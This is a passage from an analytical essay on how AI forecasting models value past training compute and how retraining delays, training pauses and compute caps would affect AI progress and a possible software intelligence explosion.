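prospective: 1 + 0.1 × (5ᵗ − 1)

The retroactive value is a minimum because it leaves out new training. Under the restart rule, each new run of the best length uses a tenth of the compute that trained the old model, so the old model remains the laboratory's best until software has improved tenfold.

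| Years after the cut | Retroactive | Prospective | Restart, best model so far | Prospective or restart without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 5 | 1.4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | at least 25 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 3 | at least 125 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 125 |

Under the restart rule, a new model overtakes the old one after about 17 months, and from then on the laboratory stays 17 months behind where it would have been. The delay in the prospective value approaches the same length. Under the retroactive rule, the cut has little effect. If the laboratory has already trained for ten years, its effective compute after one more year is 5.05 times the old value with the cut and 5.5 times without it, a difference of about 19 days of progress.

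Assuming that past spending was constant overstates the stock of old compute, because real spending has grown quickly. If spending had grown fivefold a year until the cut, then a year later the retroactive value would have grown by a factor of 5.8 and the prospective value by a factor of 1.8. Without the cut, both would have grown 25-fold. Even the retroactive rule then implies a large slowdown, but a forecaster using it would still expect a growth factor more than three times as large as under the prospective rule.

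The effect of a limit also depends on whether it caps compute or capability. If a regulator caps the FLOP of each training run, new models still improve as fast as software does, because each run gets more out of the same compute. Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which would cap capability instead. To stay within such a limit while software improves fivefold a year, a developer would have to cut its pretraining compute by a factor of five each year.

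These calculations also assume that the limit does not slow research, which uses the same kind of chips as training. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the compute used for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, X is experimental compute (the paper's E), λ is how strongly progress responds to X, and β is how fast ideas become harder to find. After an adjustment period, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of X. If experimental compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows, so a cap on all research and development compute would restrain both S and c. The paper ignores training time, but acknowledges that in reality there must be some delay before new compute and algorithms lead to deployed models.

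### Pausing training while research continues

Research done during a pause in training makes the first run afterward more valuable. Under the restart rule, a laboratory that stops training for a year and then completes a normal run has the same model it would have had on that date without the pause, provided its researchers made the same progress. If it used the idle training chips for more experiments, the model could be better.

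Recovery is slower under the prospective rule. If a laboratory that has been spending at a constant rate pauses training for a year, it ends the pause with a fifth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. A year after training resumes, it has 84 percent of what it would otherwise have had and is only about 40 days behind.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this accumulated, unused progress an overhang. They warn that it could leak to other developers, or let a company that broke the limit catch up very quickly. They also think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on pretraining would leave the most important route open. They still favour the proposal, because a delay can be useful even if progress is faster afterwards,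 and because regulators could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer it combined with restrictions on algorithmic research.

Anthropic's plans for slowing down are much more modest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a general pause infeasible and undesirable but proposed legislation to slow frontier development. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

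*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial for the date of one release, but the delay probably has little effect on later progress. If software progress is fivefold a year, methods improve by about 20 percent in six weeks, so the delayed run starts with better methods. If Anthropic instead kept the original release date and shortened a 7.5-month run by six weeks, the model would lose only 2 percent of its effective compute. A model trained in a 100-day run would lose 30 percent if the run were shortened by the same amount.

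Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a similar conclusion from the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development. The model predicts that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if research continues, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect also depends on how Anthropic uses its chips during the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used those weeks for post-training anyway.

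Reassigning researchers may matter more than delaying the next training run. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. If this slows the growth of S, the next run will start with less accumulated progress.

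Broader proposals limit research directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would stop experiments as well as training. A less drastic option would reserve perhaps 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the companies publish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping compute for capabilities research and development at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That is far longer than the estimated effect of the six-week delay, though the cap would also last much longer.

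Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. It would not restrict training compute. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Under the restart rule, a new method already can't improve the AI systems that do research until a full training run is finished, and the speed limit would add to that delay.

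Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because each generation of AI models helps build the next, but they remain modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

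## Retraining and the speed of AI-driven software progress

Once AI systems do much of AI research, the pace of software progress depends on how good they are. Any delay between finding a better training method and having a model that benefits from it then also slows the search for the next method.

In the feedback loop, AI systems do research that raises software efficiency, and higher software efficiency makes the AI systems better at research. The basic model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has the same structure. Human labour and AI capability produce algorithmic efficiency, which combines with training compute to produce more AI capability. The rule for past compute determines how long a gain in efficiency takes to raise capability. Under the retroactive rule, the effect is instant. Under the prospective rule, capability rises only as training continues, and under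 the restart rule, only when a new run is finished.

### When progress accelerates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the loop with an example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such systems. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, so efficiency would become infinite by then, though in reality some limit would stop the growth earlier.

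The growth equation from the previous section expresses the same idea, with E, the effective compute of the AI systems that do the research, in place of experimental compute:

S′ = S^(1−β) × E^λ

In these units, the constant equals 1. As before, λ measures how strongly research output responds to its input, here AI capability, and β measures how fast further improvements become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that AI research has already used up.

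Dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

g = E^λ / S^β

If E rises in proportion to S, then g = S^(λ−β), which increases as software improves if λ > β. In that case, the growth rate doubles each time software doubles 1/(λ − β) times. Many authors write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives the same threshold for a fixed stock of compute, and calls the evidence that r exceeds 1 inconclusive. Forethought cites an estimate of r = 1.4 for image recognition, the best-studied case, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its own best guess for AI research, which allows for the limits that fixed hardware puts on experiments, is between about 0.5 and 2.

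The condition r > 1 assumes that better software immediately means better researchers. Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, from March 2025, covers the case where models have to be retrained first and gives two quite different estimates of the delay.

### From five doublings to six

The short argument behind the note's first estimate starts from Davidson's median guess that, without retraining, software must double about five times before its pace doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. The five comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which uses r = 2.5 and an exponent of 0.3 on AI labour to get 5.6, then rounds it to five.

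With retraining, each round of AI progress requires a developer to improve the software and then train a model that uses it. To double the overall pace, the developer has to halve the time for both steps. Five doublings of software halve the software improvement time. The developer can then halve the training time with one more doubling of training efficiency, by using half the compute on the same chips to train an equally capable model instead of a more capable one. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

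Retraining dampens acceleration more when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If the pace of progress would double after one software doubling without retraining, it would take two with retraining. On this argument, retraining makes the most extreme scenarios much milder but changes the median one only a little, and it never turns acceleration into a slowdown.

Davidson treats the two stages as sequential but acknowledges that researchers can keep working while a model trains. In early 2025, a frontier training run lasted about three months, and one to two years passed between frontier models, so training was the shorter stage.

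### Two simulations

The second estimate comes from two spreadsheet models. Both start from the scenario used earlier to illustrate the prospective rule, in which an AI that can do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP.

The version with retraining follows the prospective rule. Half of the compute goes to research and half to further training of the same AI, whose research productivity rises in proportion to its cumulative effective training compute. Although Davidson calls this retraining, the old weights keep their full value.

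In the version without retraining, every discovery immediately makes the AI more productive, as it does under the retroactive rule when C is fixed. Davidson thinks this version suits gains that need no new training run, perhaps including those from fine-tuning.

Both versions start with software doubling about once a month, which is roughly ten times as fast as progress in early 2025, according to the note. If progress was instead tenfold a year, Epoch AI's later best guess, the starting pace would be less than four times as fast. Both versions end when capability goes to infinity. The table gives the published results, along with the number of software doublings needed to double the pace without retraining.

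| Doublings needed to double the pace | First doubling of software, months | Months to the end without retraining | Months with retraining, after a 100-day first run | Months with retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first AI took 100 days to train, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it took 30 days. Davidson concludes from these results that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training runs have become much shorter by the time it starts, or gains that need no retraining turn out to be large.

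Two figures in the note's text do not match its table. The text gives a 100-fold rise in effective training compute, and in the AI's productivity, after 200 days, but the table lists 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP on that day, which is 13 times the starting value. At day 100, the text gives "more than 3X" and the table gives 2.5.

The model is simple enough to rebuild from the description. Let R be the total research done so far and E the effective compute, both set to 1 at the start. For the case in the table's second row, the equations are

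S = R^1.5, R′ = E/60, E′ = S/200

with time in days. Solving them gives E = 1.6 on day 60, 2.6 on day 100 and 13 on day 200, so the table is right and the text is wrong. Software efficiency itself has risen about 52-fold by day 200, and the developer has used twice the original training compute. The retroactive rule would therefore put effective compute at about 104 times its starting value, close to the figure in the text. That may be a coincidence, since the same rule gives 10 on day 100.

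The rebuilt model reaches its end after about 15 months with retraining and 4 months without it, compared with the published figures of 16 and 5 months. The spreadsheet's time steps may explain the difference.

The published comparison also depends on how much compute goes to research when there is no retraining. According to the note, the version without retraining puts all of its compute into research, but both versions begin at the same research pace, and the published times fit that equal starting pace. If twice the compute meant twice the research, the version without retraining would end after about two months, and retraining would make the process more than seven times as long.

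### Why one delay is 20 percent and the other threefold

Davidson attributes the difference to the starting point. The five-to-six argument assumes that training runs have already become shorter as progress sped up. In the simulation, research suddenly becomes ten times faster when the AI in use was trained for 100 days, and adding much to those 100 days takes a long time. The simulation therefore suits a sudden automation of AI research, while the five-to-six argument suits a gradual one. The 30-day results support this explanation, because a shorter first run reduces the delay.

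The rebuilt model shows how much the first run matters.

| Length of the first run | Months to the end with retraining | Compared with no retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 24 days | 8 | 2 times |
| 30 days | 9 | 2.2 times |
| 100 days | 15 | 3.8 times |
| 225 days | 21 | 5.4 times |

The training run length in the last row is close to what Epoch AI's trend implies for the end of 2026. If the first AI able to automate AI research took that long to train, retraining would be a larger obstacle than it is in the note.

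But the starting point is only part of the explanation. In this case, software has to double three times for the pace to double. The short argument implies four doublings instead, which would take a third longer, but in Davidson's 30-day result the time doubles. The short argument omits a source of delay that the simulation includes and that can be derived from the growth equation.

### The runaway condition under each rule

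The derivation in this part is original. It holds chips fixed and assumes that research and training run at the same time. The rebuilt model provides a numerical check.

Under the prospective rule, effective compute rises only through training, so E′ = c × S, where c is constant. Suppose progress accelerates towards an end point, and call the time left τ. On a self-similar path, each stage is a faster copy of the one before, so the growth rate of software doubles whenever τ halves. Most of the AI's effective compute then comes from a recent period whose length is proportional to τ, so E is proportional to S × τ.

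Let n be the number of times software doubles while τ halves. Over the same period E doubles only n − 1 times, because the period of recent training has become half as long. The growth rate, E^λ/S^β, therefore doubles λ(n − 1) − βn times. On the steady path it doubles exactly once, which gives

n = (1 + λ)/(λ − β)

This is positive only if λ is greater than β, so the condition for runaway growth is the same as under the retroactive rule. Davidson is right that retraining doesn't prevent an explosion that would otherwise happen.

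The delay, however, is larger than 20 percent. Without retraining, the pace doubles after 1/(λ − β) software doublings, so retraining multiplies that number, n, by 1 + λ. The time left is n/g, so at the same current software growth rate, g, it also becomes 1 + λ times as long, or twice as long if λ is 1.

For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the pace of progress doubles after five doublings of software without retraining. With retraining, it doubles after ten rather than six. After six doublings, one of them used to shorten training, the AI's effective compute has doubled five times, which raises research output 32-fold. But improvements have become 2^4.8, or about 28, times as hard to find, because that difficulty depends on all six doublings. The pace has therefore risen by only 15 percent. The doubling used to shorten training made further improvements harder to find without making the AI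 more capable. Making up for this takes more doublings, which make improvements even harder to find. Retraining would add a single doubling only if improvements did not get harder to find (β = 0).

The published values of 4.3, 3, 2 and 1.5 doublings match those that λ = 1 gives for r = 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3, so the formula predicts that retraining doubles the time on the steady path. For r = 1.5, the steady path has a first run of 24 days, and the rebuilt model then takes 240 days with retraining and 120 without. A 30-day run starts close to the steady path, which is why retraining roughly doubles the time in Davidson's results for it. A 100-day run starts far from the steady path, and the AI's effective compute at first grows much more slowly than software does.

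Retraining slows progress less if λ is smaller. Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 on AI labour would make the time left 30 percent longer, not far from the original 20 percent. But they measure software by how much AI labour it provides, and they assume that each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, because a more capable model is worth more than a second copy of the old one. Halving the length of training therefore uses up two doublings of software. In terms of training efficiency, λ is then 0.6, which makes the time left 60 percent longer.

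Under the restart rule, a new model's effective compute is c × S × L, where L is the length of its run and S is the software efficiency on its first day. Davidson reports no results from Ege Erdil's from-scratch version of the simulation, but the same equation can be solved for that case. If each run is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, E is again proportional to S × τ, and the condition λ > β and the value of n stay the same. The time that progress takes does change, because methods become outdated during a run and the previous model does the research until the run ends.

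With λ = 1, software roughly doubles during each run under the quickest schedule. For β = 0.8, each run is then about 7 percent shorter than the one before, and all the remaining runs together take 15 times as long as the current one. At the start of a run, the time left is about 2.8 times what it would be without retraining.

| Rule | When better software makes the AI better | Runaway growth if | Software doublings to double the pace (λ = 1, β = 0.8) | Time left at the same software growth rate |
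|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retroactive | at once | λ > β | 5 | 1 |
| Prospective | as training continues | λ > β | 10 | 2 |
| Restart, with ever shorter runs | when each run ends | λ > β | 10 | about 2.8 |

The restart result also makes an argument in Forethought's longer report somewhat more concrete. If each run takes a fraction k of the time of the previous one, an unlimited number of runs takes 1/(1 − k) times as long as the first. Forethought gives two examples that start with a two-month run: 20 months in total for k = 0.9, and 8 months for k = 0.75. But k depends on how much software improves during each run. With λ = 1 and r = 2, each run can be a quarter shorter than the last if software improves about threefold per run. With r = 1.25, software would have to improve nearly 18-fold per run, so k = 0.75 is plausible only if the returns to research are high.

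The rules differ most if training compute is restricted. Under the retroactive rule, a ban on further training leaves the feedback loop intact, because research keeps making the existing AI more productive. Under the prospective rule, E stops rising and software progress gradually slows, whatever the value of r. When the rebuilt model applies this rule and bans training from the first day, software still improves about 25-fold in 15 months, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the training half of the compute is instead cut to a tenth and research compute is unchanged, the end is delayed from about 15 months to about 40. Under the retroactive rule, which requires no retraining, it stays at 4 months.

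### How short training runs can become

These retraining results and the five-to-six argument both assume that training runs can keep getting shorter. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot spread training across enough chips.

Some better methods shorten a training run more easily than others. If a method lets a model learn the same amount from half the text, the run needs half as many steps and takes half the time on the same chips. If the method instead halves the arithmetic in each step, the number of steps stays the same, and the run gets shorter only if the chips can finish each step faster. Communication between chips limits how fast they can finish a step, as it does when a developer adds chips to a run.

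In an extreme case, every training run would have to start from scratch and could never take less than some fixed time. Software progress would still accelerate if λ is greater than β, because each model would do more research before it is replaced than the previous model did. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the growth rate of software eventually rises by about 12 percent per run, so it doubles about every six runs, or every 20 months if each run takes 100 days. The growth rate rises without limit, but software never reaches an infinite level in finite time.

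*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines a software intelligence explosion as a growth rate that keeps rising at a sustained proportional rate, and adds that one could instead require software to become infinite in finite time. These definitions are usually equivalent, as they are in the paper's model, which has no minimum training run length. If training runs have a fixed minimum length, progress meets the first definition but not the second. A forecaster who checks only whether r exceeds 1 would miss the difference between an explosion that takes months and one that takes many years.

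Forethought points out that developers today choose the length of a training run by weighing the benefit of finishing early against the price of compute and other considerations, and that very fast progress would favour shorter runs because models would become outdated so quickly. In its example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and a developer uses a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model.

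### Gains that need no training

Some algorithmic improvements benefit an existing AI without a new training run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same growth equation and considers two cases. In one, all software progress reduces the compute needed to run an AI of a given capability. In the other, all progress reduces the compute needed to train one, so a developer can train a more capable system with a fixed stock of compute. Improvements of the first kind involve no retraining delay, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI as soon as the new code works. In the small example of AI systems writing papers, all the improvements are of this kind.

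In practice, some software progress reaches existing models and some requires training new ones. The derivation above extends to any split S = S₁ × S₂, where only S₁ reaches existing models. The result favours a fast explosion less than one might expect. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the pace still doubles only after ten software doublings unless more than 90 percent of progress (on a logarithmic scale) needs no training. This is because the final approach to an explosion depends on training, the slower part of the loop. However, gains that need no training give the developer more capable AI at each level of software. If they make up half of all progress, the time left from a given level of software falls by a third.

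The instant gains alone might also be enough to make research accelerate, even if no model is ever trained again. This happens if λ times their share of progress exceeds β, which requires a share of more than 80 percent when r = 1.25 but only more than 40 percent when r = 2.5. Davidson and Houlden estimate r at about 1 to 2 when they count only improvements in how efficiently models run, including distillation and calling smaller models for easier tasks. Not all of these gains are instant, because distillation requires training a student model.

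The calculations also assume that fixed chips leave enough compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute, and its two models give opposite answers. In the first, labour is a good substitute, and the loop could speed up without more chips. The second accounts for frontier-scale experiments needing ever more compute. In that model, labour and compute are strong complements, so extra AI researchers achieve little without extra compute. If research does need experiments at frontier scale, long training runs delay progress twice, once when researchers test an idea and again when they train a model that uses it.

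### Retraining in a larger simulation

Davidson and Houlden include retraining in a simulation that allows for uncertainty about the main parameters. The simulation begins when AI fully automates AI research, and it keeps compute constant. They draw the initial speed-up of software progress from a range of 2 to 32 times, and r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. In each run, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above its starting level.

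Davidson and Houlden account for retraining by applying the rule from the earlier note and increasing the number of doublings from N to N + 1, which hardly changes the results.

| AI progress at recent rates | Time taken | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 1 year or less | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years' worth | 4 months or less | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 1 year or less | 17% | 19% |
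| At least 10 years' worth | 4 months or less | 12% | 14% |

Retraining makes very fast progress slightly more likely in the simulations, which may seem odd. Random variation between simulations could explain differences this small, but there is also a reason to expect them. When software progress slows, a developer has more time for each training run and can train better models, so progress slows less than it otherwise would. Davidson and Houlden's rule includes this effect, and many of their simulated paths spend much of their time slowing down, either because r is below 1 from the start or because software is approaching its limit.

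The growth equation supports the direction of this effect. If λ is less than β, continued training means that it takes 1 + λ times as many software doublings for the pace to halve. It also delays acceleration by the same factor.

The small change in the results is therefore weaker evidence about a true explosion than it seems. It is an average over paths that retraining slows and paths that it helps, and the calculation uses N + 1, which leaves out the ideas used up by the extra doublings. The simulation also includes training time in its estimate of the initial speed-up, so the comparison measures only how retraining changes the later acceleration. But an AI produced by a very long training run would face most of its delay at the beginning.

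## How forecasting models have treated past training compute

Most of the main forecasting models multiply compute (C) by current software efficiency (S) and leave out the time that retraining takes. The formula S × C revalues old FLOP, as the retroactive rule does, only if C is all the compute spent so far. In several models, C is instead the compute for a new training run, so S × C is the effective compute of a model trained with today's methods, and the FLOP spent on earlier models are not counted. These models still leave out the retraining delay because they assume the developer has the new model immediately.

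The two meanings of C can lead to different forecasts. If spending levels off after growing fivefold a year, while software keeps improving fivefold a year, effective compute grows 13-fold over the next year when C is the running total. It grows only fivefold when C is the size of a run, because runs stop growing when spending does.

If the number of chips has long been fixed, however, the running total grows slowly, so the two products rise at nearly the same pace. In both, a discovery immediately improves the best AI. A simulation of AI-driven research on fixed chips can therefore behave as if the retroactive rule were true, even if its designers never meant to revalue old compute.

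### Forecasts based on the next training run

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is known as "biological anchors" because it used comparisons from biology to guess how much compute a transformative AI system would need. These ranged from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of evolution. For each future year, Cotra compared the largest training run someone would pay for with the compute required under that year's methods. Compute from earlier years plays no part in this comparison. If the requirement is F₀ with the methods of 2020, it falls to F₀/S with methods that are S times as efficient. A run of C FLOP is then large enough when C is at least F₀/S, or equivalently, when S × C is at least F₀.

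Ignoring the length of the training run was a small error at the time. Software efficiency was doubling every 16 months by Hernandez and Brown's measure, so a model that took 100 days to train was about 15 percent behind the methods available at its release. At Epoch AI's later best guess of tenfold progress a year, methods improve by nearly 90 percent in 100 days.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model is an interactive forecast that Epoch considers most similar to Cotra's. Investment in training and the price of hardware determine the "physical FLOP" available in a given year, and an adjustment for algorithmic progress turns this into "effective FLOP". For each year, the model gives the probability that someone trains a transformative model. Because physical FLOP is a yearly budget, the model can at most apply methods from December to FLOP used in January of the same year, and it cannot revalue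 a run from five years earlier.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's framework to estimate how fast AI would advance once it could do a substantial share of human work. The report first estimated how much more effective compute would be needed to get from AI that could readily perform 20 percent of tasks to AI that could perform all of them. It then simulated software research, hardware research and spending on training runs to estimate how fast effective compute would grow. The length of this period, which forecasters call takeoff, is roughly the time effective compute takes to grow by the required amount. If it must grow by a factor of 10,000 and grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years.

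This model measures requirements in compute used with 2020 algorithms, and software improvements raise the effective size of each new training run. Ignoring how long runs take matters little in a four-year takeoff, which has time for several runs, but it matters much more in a takeoff of a few months. Forethought later named the months needed to train each new generation as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, and in a 2025 note on retraining, Davidson tried to estimate the delay.

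### GATE and the division of compute

*GATE* (2025) is an economic model of AI automation in which companies divide compute between training AI systems and running them. Research improves hardware and algorithms, and adjustment costs limit how quickly companies can add compute. Epoch AI describes the model's core as an automation feedback loop, in which investment increases the compute used to train and deploy increasingly capable AI.

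A division between training and inference is compatible with all three rules, because it leaves open how the training share adds up over time.

If investment drives the loop, how a model treats past training compute may not matter much until adjustment costs or rising prices slow the growth of computing capacity.

### The AI Futures Model before August 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model, which replaced the model behind its scenario *AI 2027*. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

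Effective compute in this model was the product of software efficiency and the compute devoted to training:

E = C_train × S

S′ = S^(1−β) × (research taste) × (experiment throughput)

Research taste is skill at choosing and designing experiments. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and the compute available for experiments. An AI's research taste rises as a power of E, with each doubling of E bringing m doublings of taste. A software improvement raises E, which immediately improves the AI's taste, and better taste speeds up the next improvement. Taste alone can produce runaway progress when m > β, which is the condition λ > β from the previous section with m in place of λ.

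C_train is a fixed percentage of the compute the company has at the time, and other fixed percentages go to experiments and to AI systems that write code. The product therefore represents a new run on today's chips with today's methods. It does not revalue the FLOP that trained earlier models, but it implies that the new run takes no time.

In an online discussion after the launch, one of the model's authors came close to describing the missing delay. Asked why the model didn't let the company divide its compute among these uses in the best way, the author said the team would have liked to look into this but had expected it to affect the results less than other things. It was also unclear what "best" should mean. If the goal is to have the most capable model at the end of the year, the company should put all its compute into experiments at first, then switch all of it to training on a certain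 date. The author thought it unnatural to build a series of such deadlines into the model.

In the same reply, the author suggested converting installed chips into a training budget by multiplying the company's chips by the share of them in its largest training system and by the fraction of the year that system spends training models for release. A company with a million H100-equivalents, 40 percent of them in the system, and a three-month run each year would have a budget of 100,000 H100-equivalents averaged over the year. But the author wrote that choosing the length of the run together with the other quantities would be "a bit of a mess". The "software efficiency at the beginning of the run" is probably what matters for the finished model, and it depends on decisions the company made earlier.

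That remark describes the restart rule. Including the rule would have required the model to track past decisions as well as current ones, and the author worried that optimizing the allocation would already add equations to the system. These were reasons for not optimizing the allocation and don't show that the whole team considered the training delay and decided to omit it. Brendan Halstead, another developer of the model, later cited retraining time as one bottleneck the group had until recently failed to account for.

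### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model for METR has only eight parameters, but it still multiplies training compute, C(t), by software efficiency, S(t). In the model, software progress immediately raises the automated share of research, whether C is a running total or the budget for a new model.

| Model | What C stands for | What happens to old FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | the largest run someone would pay for | left out |
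| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | FLOP available in a given year | left out |
| Davidson, 2023 | compute for new training runs | left out |
| GATE, 2025 | the share of compute that goes to training | depends on how training adds up over time |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | the share of current compute devoted to training | left out, but a new run takes no time |
| METR's model, February 2026 | "compute" | revalued if C is a running total, otherwise left out |

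### The revision of August 2026

The AI Futures Model now simulates the training run of the leading AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they made this change because software improvements need training to take effect, and that the change lowers the chance of very fast takeoffs. The idea came from their work on Plan A, the group's proposal for slowing AI development through an international agreement.

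Their post describes the revision in words, without equations. The description excludes the retroactive rule for any improvement that works through training. It fits both of the other rules because it doesn't specify whether the simulated run continues from old weights or starts again, which would slow takeoff more.

The description also makes no exception for improvements that need no training, such as better prompts, scaffolds and inference code. A simulation in which all software progress took effect only through training would somewhat underestimate the speed of takeoff.

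The AI Futures Project charts the revision's effect separately under Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's parameter estimates, and summarizes it as "a somewhat slower takeoff". Lifland's earlier parameters help explain why the effect was modest. Under them, research taste alone had a 38 percent chance of producing runaway progress, and the median simulation took five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. A training run of seven and a half months is an eighth of five years but longer than an entire six-month takeoff, so simulating the run removes many of the fastest takeoffs and barely affects the slow ones. Davidson and Houlden found that continued training can even help in simulations where progress would have slowed down anyway.

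The published forecasts do not follow the revised model exactly. Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect a faster takeoff than it predicts, and Lifland's main reason is that AI will also automate hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead randomly caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, to allow for faster hardware progress. Halstead also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. Like simulating the training run, this minimum mainly changes the shortest takeoffs.

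### Why a model of compute limits needs a training run

A second reason for the revision was to predict the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. The old formula was unsuited to this. If C_train is the compute a company currently devotes to training, and a government cuts it to a tenth, S × C_train immediately falls to a tenth too, even though the company still has its finished model, which works as well as before.

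A modeller could patch the formula by letting the company keep its best model so far. They could also make C a running total, although the cut in compute would then barely affect the result. Neither version can describe a company that slowly improves its existing model by continuing to train it on fewer chips.

The cap that Larsen and Dean propose would cover experiments, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal use of AI for any of these. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and development, so a 15 percent cap would cut this use by more than three quarters. The cap would reduce future software progress by limiting experiments, and would delay the benefit of past progress by limiting training. The product S × C_train combines these two effects, but a simulation that models training and research separately can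 show how a company might shift compute between them.

### The date of automated coding and the speed afterwards

The rule a model uses for past training compute has little effect on its forecast of when AI will automate coding. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it could use only one of the two for coding. Forecasters work out the capability this requires from recent trends, so any constant factor between the rules cancels out.

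The AI Futures Project converts effective compute into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The group assumes that the index rises by a fixed number of points each time effective compute grows tenfold, and it sets the present level to 161 points and the present growth to 15 points a year. If a different rule halved every value of effective compute, past and future, the conversion would use a different starting value and predict the same index scores.

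The group's simplest method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It doesn't use effective compute, so its forecast doesn't depend on the value of old compute. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 at present and 20 for an automated coder. He also estimates that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts automated coding in May 2028.

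AI assistance may speed up software progress before it automates coding, so growth won't be perfectly steady. A calculation with the three rules suggests that this makes only a small difference. Suppose coding becomes automated when effective compute reaches 100 times its present level, spending keeps growing fivefold a year, and software progress jumps from fivefold to tenfold a year. Under the retroactive rule, the threshold is 430 days away. It comes about 18 days later under the prospective rule or the restart rule with 100-day runs, and about 40 days later under the restart rule with 225-day runs.

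Forecasters disagree much more about other inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. A later update to Davidson's 2023 model raised its estimate of yearly growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold. Together with one other change, this moved the predicted date of full economic automation from 2040 to about 2030.

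The timing of a single release may still depend on the rule. Halstead notes that the model's input data do not account very precisely for a rumoured "pretraining overhang" of unused research progress. A forecaster who measures the trend just before a new run uses this progress will predict a date that is too late, and one who measures it just after may predict one that is too early.

The same delay has a much greater effect once AI does the research, as in the rebuilt version of Davidson's simulation. Software progress then keeps accelerating, and past trends in effective compute cannot show how far the latest trained model lags behind the latest methods.

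### When the simpler product is good enough

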